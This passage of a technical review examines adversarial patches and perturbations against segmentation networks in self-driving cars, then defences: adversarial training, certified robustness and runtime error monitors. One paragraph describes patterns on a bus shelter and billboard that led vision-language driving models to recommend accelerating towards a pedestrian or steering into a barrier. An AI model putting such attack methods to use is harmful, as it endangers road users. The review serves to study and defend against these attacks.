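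OmniPatch transfers better because Aggarwal and colleagues compute it on two dissimilar networks, first on SegFormer alone and then on SegFormer and PIDNet-S together. Changes to the patch that harm one network's segmentation can improve the other's, so an extra loss term favours changes that harm both. Aggarwal and colleagues place the patch where SegFormer is least certain of its labels, which on Cityscapes is around poles. The table shows mIoU in per cent for the four networks not used to compute the patch.

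| Network | No patch | Random colours | Earlier patch | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 86.8 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 73.9 |
| PIDNet-L | 90.4 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 75.3 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.5 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 64.1 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 60.4 |

A loss of 7 to 15 points is substantial for an attacker without any prior access to the network. But all four targets are convolutional, so the experiment does not show that the attack would transfer to an unfamiliar transformer. PIDNet-L's score without a patch is also higher than the best Cityscapes results of far larger networks, which suggests that the network had been trained on the test images or that the scoring differed. Aggarwal and colleagues leave printed tests and changing weather to future work. Judging by how the Pisa group's results changed between Cityscapes and CARLA, the losses on a real road would probably be smaller.

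### Where segmentation sits in a driving system

Whether a wrong label map makes the car act wrongly depends on how the car uses it. In a modular system, separate stages handle perception, tracking, planning and control. If the planner checks its path against a free-space map made from the camera's label map, a labeling error can affect the car's motion fairly directly. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, the free-space map marks the pedestrian's position as free, and the car depends on another stage to correct the error.

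Many systems of 2025 and 2026 label the cells of a top-down grid directly, without necessarily producing a label map of each camera image. An occupancy grid also drops most of the classes and estimates whether each cell, often a small cube of space, contains something solid. An unfamiliar object can then count as occupied space without matching a known class, which removes one weakness of fixed class lists. For these systems, mIoU on Cityscapes images measures a different output from the one the planner uses.

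End-to-end networks turn camera images into a planned path or a driving command. Some keep segmentation as an intermediate step. UniAD, a research system from 2023, segments the road layout in a top-down view and predicts future occupancy before planning a path. Others produce no segmentation, so a printed pattern can change the driving decision and testers have no label map in which to see the error. Car makers publish little about the networks in their production cars, so it is hard to tell how much any given car model depends on segmentation.

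An experiment on driving models that take images and answer in text gives some idea of this last kind of failure. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three such models, all built on vision-language models, in the CARLA simulator. A pattern on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and one on a motorway billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 73.5 to 76.0 per cent of frames, compared with 4 to 6 per cent without an attack. These figures are for recommendations, not collisions.

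### When a fooled network leads to wrong driving

The clearest evidence on driving behaviour comes from object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, examined published attacks that use printed patterns to hide a stop sign. They printed the signs, filmed them on a roadside approach from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each distance range. They then ran a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking, and deleted its stop-sign detections at those rates.

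The attacks hid the sign in about 45 per cent of cases on average, and the most effective one hid it in 71 per cent. The car still stopped correctly in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 km/h). The patterns worked mainly at long range, where the car did not yet need to react. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames.

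A tracker keeps an object between frames and drops it only after a set number of consecutive misses. One setting in the study was a limit of six. If the chance of a miss in each frame is 9.6 per cent, the probability of six in a row is less than one in a million. If the chance is 98 per cent, the probability is 89 per cent. The average success rate of an attack is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the car, which depends on whether the attack succeeds almost continuously just before the braking point.

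Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around that stretch of road, and the car then ran the stop sign in about 70 per cent of runs. When they varied the tracker and the braking strength for one detector at 35 miles per hour, the redesigned attack still caused violations in about 98 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent for the original. Even a tracker that waited for 40 misses did not prevent the violations.

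They repeated the test with patterned T-shirts that hide pedestrians, inserting the patterns digitally into real videos. The original attack led to collisions in 47 per cent of the simulated runs, and the redesigned one in 82 per cent. The reassuring result for stop signs therefore does not hold for every object, even with older attacks.

The simulation may also have overstated the tracker's performance. It deleted detections independently in each frame, but successive frames show nearly the same view, so a real detector that misses a sign once will probably miss it again in the next frame. Long runs of misses should therefore be more common with a real detector than in the simulation.

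Neither Nesti and colleagues nor Rossolini and colleagues measured how a car would respond to the altered label maps, but the same reasoning applies to their poster. Its effect grew as the car came closer. At 50 km/h, a car needs 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and 28 metres if it brakes gently at 3.4 metres per second squared. A pattern that disturbs the labels only within the last 15 metres takes effect too late to hide a pedestrian beside it from a car that was already braking, but it could still create a false obstacle and cause a sudden stop.

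### How much tracking and other sensors absorb

A free-space map or occupancy grid can also combine many frames, so that a single wrong one hardly changes it. This works well against errors that flicker, but a poster stays in one place and may produce the same error at the same spot for as long as it is in view. In the tests by Fernandez and colleagues, unsafe recommendations lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row, at one frame every half second. Removing them would require filtering over 3 or 4 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 25 to 33 metres.

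A second sensor protects better, because a pattern that causes errors in a segmentation network has no particular effect on radar or a laser scanner. If the laser scanner detects something solid where the label map shows road, the car can brake for it. The benefit depends on how different the two sensing methods are, and on which one the system gives priority when their results conflict.

Measuring distance does not by itself provide an independent check, because patterns can also mislead a stereo camera. The camera finds the same point in two images and calculates its distance from the shift between them. A regularly repeating pattern offers several equally good matches, and a wrong match gives a wrong distance. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity to make a commercial stereo camera place obstacles up to 20 metres too far away or 12 metres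 too close. In a real driving test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at up to 40 km/h.

For the driving test, the researchers projected a pattern like a chequerboard onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The car behind it braked for a real obstacle but misjudged its distance. Making an obstacle seem farther away would be more dangerous, since the car might brake too late. The researchers also note that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker.

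One faulty camera can also be enough to distort a stereo depth estimate. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched glass cover over one lens of a stereo camera and left the other clean. The combined depth estimate then contained a dense false surface much closer than the real scene.

The two studies' results rule out the assumption that a second sensing method will be right whenever the first is wrong, but they do not show that a poster could defeat a car with cameras, radar and a laser scanner. Neither study attacked segmentation and depth at the same time, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues concentrated on stereo vision, although they also evaluated a model that combines it with laser measurements.

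### What the safety standards ask for

Two international documents are directly relevant to a car maker that wants to rely on such a network. One of them, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. An example is a segmentation network that works exactly as trained but labels a pedestrian as road. The maker has to identify the conditions that can trigger such failures, test the system in scenarios known to be hazardous, search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

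ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (a preliminary form of standard) published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Makers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, justify their training and test data, design the surrounding system to limit the effect of errors, and support the whole safety argument with evidence that they continue to gather after the car is on sale. Neither document sets a minimum mIoU or a patch size that a network must withstand.

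ISO 21448 doesn't cover deliberate attacks, which fall under a separate security standard, ISO/SAE 21434. This division is awkward for printed patterns. A striped fence that confuses the depth estimate is a triggering condition that the maker should look for, but the same stripes on an attacker's poster are a security threat. Testing for both together would make sense, since the car has to cope with the same image either way.

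No real crash is publicly known to have resulted from an attack on a segmentation network, and none of the studies here reports one. Such a crash might be hard to recognise, because the car's records would look much the same whether a poster caused the network to miss a pedestrian or the network simply missed them. Investigators would need the original camera frames and the network itself to tell the two apart.

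## Training for robustness and proving it

The easiest way to protect a network is to alter images slightly before it labels them. An adversarial perturbation depends on exact colour values, so a little blurring or compression can disrupt it. Researchers who compared eight architectures in 2017 tested this on the one they had found most robust, the three-size version of DeepLab v2. They recompressed PASCAL VOC photographs as JPEG files of random quality, blurred them by random amounts, shifted their colours or turned them grey. All four changes weakened an iterative attack, especially JPEG compression and blurring, and changed IoU on clean images by at most about 2 per cent.

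The attack in that test did not account for the transformation. The researchers then averaged the attack's gradient over ten random versions of the transformation, a method called expectation over transformation that attackers also use for printed patterns. JPEG and blur now helped only marginally, and the two colour changes did not help at all. JPEG compression has no usable gradient because it rounds numbers, so the attack computed the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged.

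Later defences clean the image with a filter or a second network. Croce and colleagues note that researchers have tested these only with limited attacks, and that stronger tests broke similar defences for whole-image classifiers.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the network itself by training it on perturbed images. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

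where x is a training image, y its correct label map, δ the perturbation, and E the average over the training data. The inner maximum is an attack on the network as it currently stands. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. The perturbations have to be computed afresh as the weights change, because those that fooled yesterday's network may be harmless to today's.

Each attack step takes about as much computing as a normal training step, so training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much computing as normal training. The problem is worse for segmentation, because a short attack is too weak to change most of the labels, so the network learns to resist only weak attacks. Two attack steps and 50 epochs (passes through the training data) are enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust. When Croce and colleagues trained the segmentation network UPerNet on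 PASCAL VOC that way, its pixel accuracy under perturbations of 4 grey levels was 2.6 per cent. Training for 300 epochs raised this to 86.5 per cent, but took 18 times as much computing as 50 epochs of normal training.

### The rise and fall of DDC-AT

Dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training (DDC-AT), introduced in 2021, perturbs half of the training images. During training, it also sorts pixels into groups and handles them in separate branches of the network. A PSPNet trained this way labelled 92.8 per cent of clean PASCAL VOC pixels correctly and also seemed to resist attacks.

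SegPGD first exposed its weakness at a budget of 8. Croce and colleagues then attacked it with SEA, their ensemble of three attacks, at a budget of only 2, and pixel accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent, compared with 3.9 and 7.1 per cent under the older attacks. A still weaker test can make a network look far more robust than it is. On Cityscapes, Halmosi and colleagues found that one version of Dense Adversary Generation lowered a DDC-AT network's image-averaged mIoU only from 49.6 to 45.3 per cent, whereas their ten attacks together lowered it to 0.02.

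The training did have some effect. In tests by Matyasko and colleagues on Cityscapes, a DDC-AT network kept 62.9 per cent pixel accuracy under a TsallisPGD attack of a quarter of a grey level, while a normally trained network kept 7.2 per cent. At one grey level, the DDC-AT network's accuracy fell to 4.1 per cent, and to 2.7 per cent under the most damaging single attack. Most of the protection therefore applied to changes too small to store in an image file.

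Halmosi and colleagues found that every network trained on half clean and half perturbed images had close to zero accuracy at a budget of 8. These networks included their own retrained versions of SegPGD-AT, which uses SegPGD to make its training images. Networks trained only on perturbed images did better, but lost much of their accuracy on clean images.

### Starting from a robust classifier

Segmentation networks usually start from the encoder of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which is not robust, so adversarial training has to build robustness from scratch. PIR-AT, the method of Croce and colleagues, starts instead from a publicly available, adversarially trained classifier. Only the decoder starts from random weights, and the rest of the procedure is ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 4.

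The table shows pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC, in per cent, for UPerNet with the same encoder design throughout. SEA computed the attacks.

| Starting encoder | Attack steps in training | Epochs | Clean | 4 grey levels | 8 grey levels | 12 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 | 9.3 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 22.0 |
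| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 28.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 | 23.7 |

When training starts from robust weights, 50 epochs achieve about as much as 300 without them. The best network classifies 71.7 per cent of pixels correctly under attacks of up to 8 grey levels. Its accuracy on clean images is 92.7 per cent, only slightly below the 93.4 per cent of a normally trained network. Later tests at 8 grey levels gave similar results. TsallisPGD lowered accuracy to 72.8 per cent, and a combination of several of its variants lowered it to 71.2 per cent.

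The method works less well on harder data such as ADE20K, which has 150 classes. There, the same kind of network kept 55.5 per cent accuracy at 4 grey levels and 26.4 per cent at 8. Its mIoU at 8 grey levels was 4.9 per cent, compared with 31.7 per cent on clean images. PSPNet with an older encoder also gained less, keeping 50.6 per cent accuracy on PASCAL VOC at 8 grey levels.

### The gap for street scenes

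Croce and colleagues trained their robust networks on PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, not on Cityscapes. The networks trained for robustness on Cityscapes either perform much worse or have been tested less stringently.

One of the newer methods is EroSeg-AT, from January 2026 (Song, Zhou and colleagues, *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*). Its attack starts with pixels that the network labels correctly but with confidence below 0.8, many of them near the outlines of objects. It then raises this threshold to 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98 over the next three steps, so the errors spread from uncertain pixels to more stable ones. This is meant to overcome the context that otherwise helps the network correct isolated errors.

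All the networks in the next table are versions of DeepLabV3, trained on Cityscapes and attacked with a budget of 8. The last two rows come from the EroSeg-AT experiments and the others from Halmosi and colleagues.

| Training | Clean mIoU (%) | mIoU under attack (%) | Attack in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.0 | 0.0 | ten attacks, worst result |
| DDC-AT | 64.0 | 0.04 | ten attacks, worst result |
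| PGD, perturbed images only | 34.8 | 15.7 | ten attacks, worst result |
| SegPGD, perturbed images only | 33.3 | 20.7 | ten attacks, worst result |
| Normal | 60.1 | 1.5 | PGD, 20 steps |
| EroSeg-AT, 7 attack steps | 50.9 | 25.4 | PGD, 20 steps |

EroSeg-AT has the best score under attack and loses less clean accuracy than training on perturbed images alone. But Song and colleagues tested it only with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, an older method from research on classifiers. Its score was still falling as the attack grew longer, from 33.1 per cent after 10 steps to 25.4 after 20. It also trains on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, as did the networks that collapsed in the ten-attack test. Until someone repeats that test on EroSeg-AT, 25.4 per cent is only an upper limit on its score under attack, and the true figure may be far lower.

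The two networks trained only on perturbed images have the more trustworthy scores. They classified 48 and 69 per cent of pixels correctly under the ten attacks, so adversarial training can work on street scenes. However, their mIoU on clean images is about half that of the normal network. A car maker using either network would accept that loss of accuracy on every drive to protect against attacks that may never happen.

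### Small objects in robust networks

A robust network can keep high pixel accuracy under attack by segmenting large objects correctly, even if it fails on small ones. Halmosi and colleagues found this pattern in the PIR-AT networks when they compared two ways of averaging IoU. When pixels were pooled over the whole PASCAL VOC test set, the smaller network's mIoU fell from 72.1 to 32.8 per cent under attack. When IoU was averaged over images, which gives small objects more influence, it fell from 74.1 to 13.2 per cent.

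In one example, the attack erased several small birds completely but left much of a large bird intact. The large share of background pixels also inflates the results. Without them, the larger PIR-AT network's accuracy under attack was 55.5 per cent instead of 70.6.

The other networks in the study, including all those trained on Cityscapes, did not show this difference between the two averages, so it is unclear whether a PIR-AT network for street scenes would have the same bias. If it did, it would miss distant pedestrians first, and the usual scores would hardly reflect it.

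### Training against one fixed pattern

An attacker who must use the same pattern on every frame is easier to defend against. This threat matters for cars because a semi-transparent sticker on the camera lens adds roughly the same pattern to every image. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019) adapted adversarial training to this threat in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*.

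Computing a true universal perturbation at every training step would take too long. Their method instead splits each training batch into small groups of images and computes one shared perturbation per group. A shared perturbation is more constrained than one made for a single image, but less constrained than one that has to work on all images. The worst-case losses are therefore ordered as

universal ≤ shared by a group ≤ separate for each image

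Standard adversarial training minimises the right-hand side. Shared training requires no more computation and minimises the middle term, which is closer to the universal loss that matters here.

On Cityscapes, Mummadi and colleagues hardened an FCN-8s in both ways, which lowered its IoU on clean images from 49.3 to about 45 per cent. They then searched for the smallest budget, in grey levels, at which an attack succeeded on 95 per cent of the pixels. "Chosen scene" means that the attack had to make the network output the label map of one particular street.

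| Training | Universal pattern, chosen scene | Universal pattern, any error | Separate perturbation for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.9 | 8.5 | about 3 |
| Standard adversarial | 62.5 | 25 | 11 |
| Shared adversarial | 111.7 | 47.8 | 5.9 |

The attacker needs more than five times the original budget to impose a false scene on the network with shared training. At that strength, the false street is clearly visible in the image and dominates the real one. Better attacks might succeed with a smaller budget. The universal patterns were tested on only 16 images.

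Shared training protects less well against perturbations made for a single image. Mummadi and colleagues explain that these perturbations can weaken real edges, such as those of a window sill. An attacker makes a universal pattern without knowing the image, so the pattern can only add structure from the false scene, and shared training mainly teaches the network to ignore added structure.

### Certificates by adding noise

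Every result so far depends on which attacks the testers tried. A certificate instead proves that a pixel's label cannot change under any perturbation within a stated limit.

Randomised smoothing was the first method to provide such proofs for large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and a label appears with a probability above τ, then no perturbation smaller than

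R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

can change the smoothed label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.17.

R limits the overall size of the perturbation, not the change in each colour value separately. This size, called the ℓ₂ norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values. Colour values run from 0 to 1 here.

A classifier needs one certificate per image, and a segmentation network needs one per pixel. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) describes two ways in which randomized smoothing fails as a result. If the whole label map has to stay the same, a single unstable pixel on the edge of a tree can prevent certification of the entire image. If each pixel has its own certificate, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, because the label probabilities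 are estimated from a limited number of noisy copies of the image, and these chances add up across pixels.

A full Cityscapes image has 2,097,152 pixels. If each pixel's certificate has a 0.1 per cent chance of being false, up to about 2,100 certificates per image could be false. The simplest way to keep the chance of any false certificate in an image at 0.1 per cent is to divide that figure by the number of pixels, which allows each certificate an error chance of about one in two billion.

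Suppose the tester uses 100 noisy copies and τ = 0.75. For a single claim, at least 89 copies have to agree on the label. With the correction for two million claims, at least 98 have to agree. A pixel that receives the same label 95 per cent of the time would pass the first test more than 99 per cent of the time, but the second only about 12 per cent. The tester can use more copies, which takes longer, or certify fewer pixels.

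SegCertify, an algorithm by Fischer and colleagues, combines such a correction with the option to abstain. It gives no label to pixels with too little agreement, so they no longer spoil the result for the others. Most of these pixels lie where two classes meet. On Cityscapes, the method certified the correct label for up to 88 per cent of pixels, with an mIoU of about 60 per cent.

Low abstention alone does not show that a network is robust. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (November 2026) reports that with very strong noise a network abstained less often while its mIoU was close to zero, because its predictions had collapsed. The paper certifies segmentation against changes in an image's content instead of arbitrary noise, but it does so on photographs of faces, so its results are weak evidence about road scenes. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis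 in High Dimensional Space* (2025) replaces smoothing with conformal inference, a statistical method for deriving bounds that hold with a stated probability.

### Certificates in a tenth of a second

Smoothing is far too slow for a moving car. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) avoid the noisy copies by constraining every layer so that the network's output can never change by more than its input does. Such a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

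The scores then give the certificate directly. If the best class at a pixel leads the next by a margin m, no perturbation smaller than m/√2 can change the label, so a margin of 0.2 gives a limit of 0.14. An attacker who wants to change several pixels has to divide the perturbation among them, and the squares of their limits can add up to no more than the square of the perturbation's total size. If every pixel has a limit of 0.01, a perturbation of size 0.1 can change at most (0.1 / 0.01)² = 100 of them. Sorting the pixels by limit and counting up from the smallest, until the next one would push the sum of squares over the square of the total, gives the worst case for a whole image.

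The next table compares the two methods on Cityscapes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, using an A100 GPU. A pixel counts as certified only if its label is also correct.

| Limit (ℓ₂) | Method | Network runs per image | Certified pixels (%) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Built-in limit | 1 | 81.8 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5 | 60 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1 | 62 s |
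| 0.17 | Built-in limit | 1 | 77.3 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9 | 60 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8 | 63 s |

SegCertify can certify more pixels, but it takes just over a minute per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 900 metres in that time. LocalizedLP is a more refined smoothing method that uses the fact that each label depends mostly on nearby pixels. It took about 20 minutes (1,204 seconds) per image.

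The faster method is less accurate. When Massena and colleagues trained their constrained DeepLabV3 for accuracy alone, it reached an mIoU of 51.8 per cent on Cityscapes, against 64.6 for the same design without constraints. That version was still too fragile to give useful certificates, so the network in the table has larger margins but even lower accuracy. The method also doesn't work with standard transformers, because their attention layers have no fixed limit on how much they amplify a change.

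The guarantee is weakest for the class person, which a car most needs to detect. On clean images, the constrained network had an IoU of 47.4 per cent for this class. The guaranteed IoU was 31.8 per cent at a limit of 0.01, 11.4 per cent at 0.05 and only 3.8 per cent at 0.1, even though the certificate still covered 81.8 per cent of all pixels at 0.1. The guaranteed IoUs are pessimistic because the calculation allows changes to the label map that no real perturbation could produce. They leave open whether an attacker could erase the pedestrians from the label map.

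### How small the certified limits are

A limit of 0.17 equals 43 grey levels for the whole image. An attacker could reach it by changing one colour value by 43 levels, or every colour value in a 25 × 25 pixel square by one level. If the attacker changed all 3.1 million colour values of a 1024 × 1024 image equally, each could change by 0.024 grey levels.

A perturbation that changes every value by one grey level has a size of about 7, some 40 times the certified limit. At 8 grey levels, the usual maximum for attacks, the size is about 56. The certificate does not even cover the camera's own rounding of colours to whole levels. Rounding errors average about 0.29 levels, which adds up to a size of 2, or twelve times the limit, although such random errors seldom change a label. Rain, darkness and a roadside poster change the image even more, so the certificate does not cover them either.

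### Certificates against patches

An adversarial poster changes few pixels but can change them completely, so robustness to it needs a different kind of proof. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) presents Demasked Smoothing, which hides parts of the image in turn, fills the gaps with an inpainting network (one that reconstructs missing areas from their surroundings) and segments each reconstructed version. The method works with any segmentation network, needs no retraining and has two modes.

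Recovery mode is meant to output the correct label despite the patch. The method divides the image into columns as wide as the largest patch it should withstand, and makes five versions of the image, each showing only every fifth column. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two versions. If all five versions produce the same label for a pixel in the clean image, at least three will still produce that label after any attack, so the majority vote stays the same.

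Detection mode guarantees only that an attack will be noticed. The method slides a masking column across the image so that at least one position hides the patch completely. A pixel is certified if its label at every mask position matches its label in the unmasked image. An attacker may still change the label in the unmasked image, but it will then differ from the label obtained with the patch hidden, which triggers an alert. The normal label map stays as accurate as before, but the method raises some false alerts on clean images.

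On ADE20K, detection certified 63 per cent of pixels against a patch covering 1 per cent of the image, and recovery certified 46 per cent against a patch covering 0.5 per cent. On five V100 GPUs running in parallel, detection averaged 3.6 seconds per image and recovery 2.2 seconds over 2,000 images.

For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a poster of 1 × 2 metres covers 0.5 per cent of a Cityscapes image at 28 metres and 1 per cent at 20 metres. These are the largest patch sizes Yatsura and colleagues tested for recovery and detection respectively, and a closer poster would exceed them. A car at 50 km/h needs 16 to 28 metres to stop, so the guarantee would stop applying at about the distance where braking has to begin. The guarantee also covers only one patch, although two smaller ones often did more damage in the tests on Cityscapes images.

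Small objects are again a likely weak point. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide can fit inside a single column and would then be visible in only one of the five versions used for recovery. If the inpainting network fills that column with empty road in the other four, the vote removes the pedestrian even in a scene with no patch. Detection mode would keep the pedestrian in the label map but raise a false alert there.

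## Catching wrong segmentations while the car drives

Many errors remain despite training and certificates, so a car also has to detect bad label maps while driving. It has no hand-drawn labels to compare them with, so a monitor can only check for warning signs in the network's probabilities, its internal features, or how its labels change when the input changes.

### Confidence and calibration

The simplest warning sign is a low softmax probability. The probability of the winning class is the pixel's confidence, and the values for all pixels form a confidence map. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, use two measures that take more of the probabilities into account:

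E = −(1 / log K) · Σ p_k log p_k, and D = 1 − p₁ + p₂

Here K is the number of classes, p_k the probability of class k, and p₁ and p₂ the two largest probabilities. The entropy E and the margin measure D are both 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. Suppose a network with 19 classes gives a pixel on a lorry probabilities of 0.6 for truck, 0.3 for bus and 0.1 for road. D is 0.7, because bus is half as probable as truck, but E is only 0.30, because the other 16 classes have zero probability.

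Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 90 per cent of the pixels with a confidence of 0.9 have the right label. To check this, a tester groups the pixels of labelled images by confidence. The figures in this table are invented.

| Mean confidence | Share of all pixels | Share labelled correctly | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
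| 0.60 | 8% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.012 |

The last column adds up to 0.032, which is the expected calibration error (ECE). This network is overconfident in every group, but the ECE looks small because most pixels belong to the group with the smallest gap.

A low ECE does not make confidence useful for finding errors. A network that was right at 92 per cent of pixels and reported 0.92 at every one would have an ECE of zero, but its wrong pixels would have the same confidence as its correct ones. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, measured calibration and error-finding separately on street images with bad weather, raindrops on the lens and other disturbances. A network with a DINOv2 encoder had an ECE of 1.7 per cent, but a confidence threshold that kept 95 per cent of its correct pixels also let through 38 per cent of the wrong ones.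 An ensemble of networks had confidence values much further from its true accuracy, with an ECE of 52.7 per cent, but they ranked the pixels slightly better, and the equivalent threshold let through 35 per cent of the wrong ones.

### Why confidence can be high on an unknown object

Softmax always divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street image in which DeepLabV3+ labelled a tiger as a person with high confidence.

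Softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores. If a tiger matches every class badly but matches person least badly, person still receives most of the probability. Strong responses to an unfamiliar texture can make this worse. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the winning class 84 per cent. If the texture doubles all the features that feed the last layer, the scores become roughly 6, 2 and 0, and the winner's share rises to 98 per cent. Training on Cityscapes does not correct this, because the loss skips pixels outside the 19 classes, so the network is never trained to give strange objects low confidence.

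### Predicting the IoU of each region

A few low-confidence pixels are weak evidence of an error, since confidence drops along almost every outline. MetaSeg, the method of Rottmann and colleagues, instead rates whole regions, which are connected patches of pixels with the same predicted label. For each region, it computes 15 numbers, including the region's size, its ratio of area to boundary length (low for small or ragged regions), and the averages of E and D over the whole region, its interior and its boundary.

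These numbers and the region's average class probabilities are the inputs to two simple models, which the developer fits in advance on labelled images. A linear regression predicts the region's IoU as a weighted sum of the inputs. A logistic regression predicts whether the region overlaps any true region of its class. While the car drives, both models need only the network's normal output, so they add little computation.

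On the 500 Cityscapes validation images, DeepLabV3+ produced 45,194 regions large enough to rate, and a quarter of them overlapped no true region of their class. The linear model explained 75 per cent of the variation in IoU, compared with 49 per cent for average entropy alone. Its IoU predictions were typically off by about 0.18. For a version of DeepLabV3+ with a smaller, less accurate encoder, the linear model explained 81 per cent of the variation and was typically off by 0.13.

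The yes-or-no model was less impressive, because it was right for 81.9 per cent of regions when calling every region genuine would have been right for 74.9 per cent. It caught 6,851 false regions and missed 4,480. Its overall accuracy implies that it also rejected about 3,700 genuine regions, or seven per image. The test was also lenient, since a region counted as genuine if it shared even one pixel with a true one.

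MetaSeg also doesn't detect missed objects. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, the label map contains no pedestrian region to rate, and the road region that includes the pedestrian still has an IoU close to 1. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) therefore treats falsely detected and missed objects as separate problems.

*MetaFusion* (2019) looks for missed objects by dividing each class's probability by how common the class is in the training data. Suppose road makes up 40 per cent of the training pixels and person 1 per cent. If the network gives a pixel 0.9 for road and 0.1 for person, the division gives 2.25 and 10, so the pixel is labelled person. This produces many extra regions of rare classes, and a version of MetaSeg then discards those it predicts to be false. The method can recover a pedestrian only if the network gave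 person enough probability. With 0.999 for road and 0.001 for person, the results would be about 2.5 and 0.1, and the pixel would still be labelled road.

### Tests with unknown objects

Fishyscapes tests whether a monitor can find objects that belong to none of the 19 classes. One part pastes cut-out animals, furniture and other objects into Cityscapes images. Another uses newly collected web images and changes every three months, so that developers cannot tune a method to a fixed set of objects. The third, based on the Lost & Found dataset, contains real photographs of small obstacles on the road. On this part, Blum and colleagues found that softmax confidence had an average precision (here calculated over pixels) of 1.8 per cent, while the best method reached 34.3 per cent.

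*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real images, divided into two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 varied web photographs in which unknown objects can appear anywhere and fill about 14 per cent of the pixels. The obstacle track has 327 images and scores only the road area. Its obstacles, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, fill 0.12 per cent of the pixels, which makes this track closer to what a car needs. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025), a review of the field, also focuses on road obstacles.

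The table gives two scores for each track, in per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the unknown-object pixels. The object score counts connected regions, so small objects matter as much as large ones. It is 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP), averaged over several overlap thresholds.

| Method | Anomalies: false-alarm rate | Anomalies: object score | Obstacles: false-alarm rate | Obstacles: object score |
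|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72.0 | 5.9 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| Image resynthesis | 25.9 | 12.9 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| SynBoost | 61.9 | 11.5 | 3.1 | 40.4 |
| Maximised entropy | 15.0 | 34.5 | 0.8 | 54.2 |

Image resynthesis uses a second network to redraw the street from the label map, then compares the result with the photograph. If the label map shows road where a dog is standing, the redrawn image shows road there too, and the difference reveals the dog. SynBoost, a later method of this type, also trains on examples of unknown objects. Maximised entropy trains the segmentation network itself on such examples, pushing the class probabilities for these objects towards equal values.

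### Scoring pixels or using rejected masks

Mask classification gives each proposed region one class. Its class sums at a pixel do not have to add up to 1, so all of them can be low. If no query produces a mask for a mattress on the road, every sum there is close to zero, and the monitor can flag the mattress as fitting none of the known classes.

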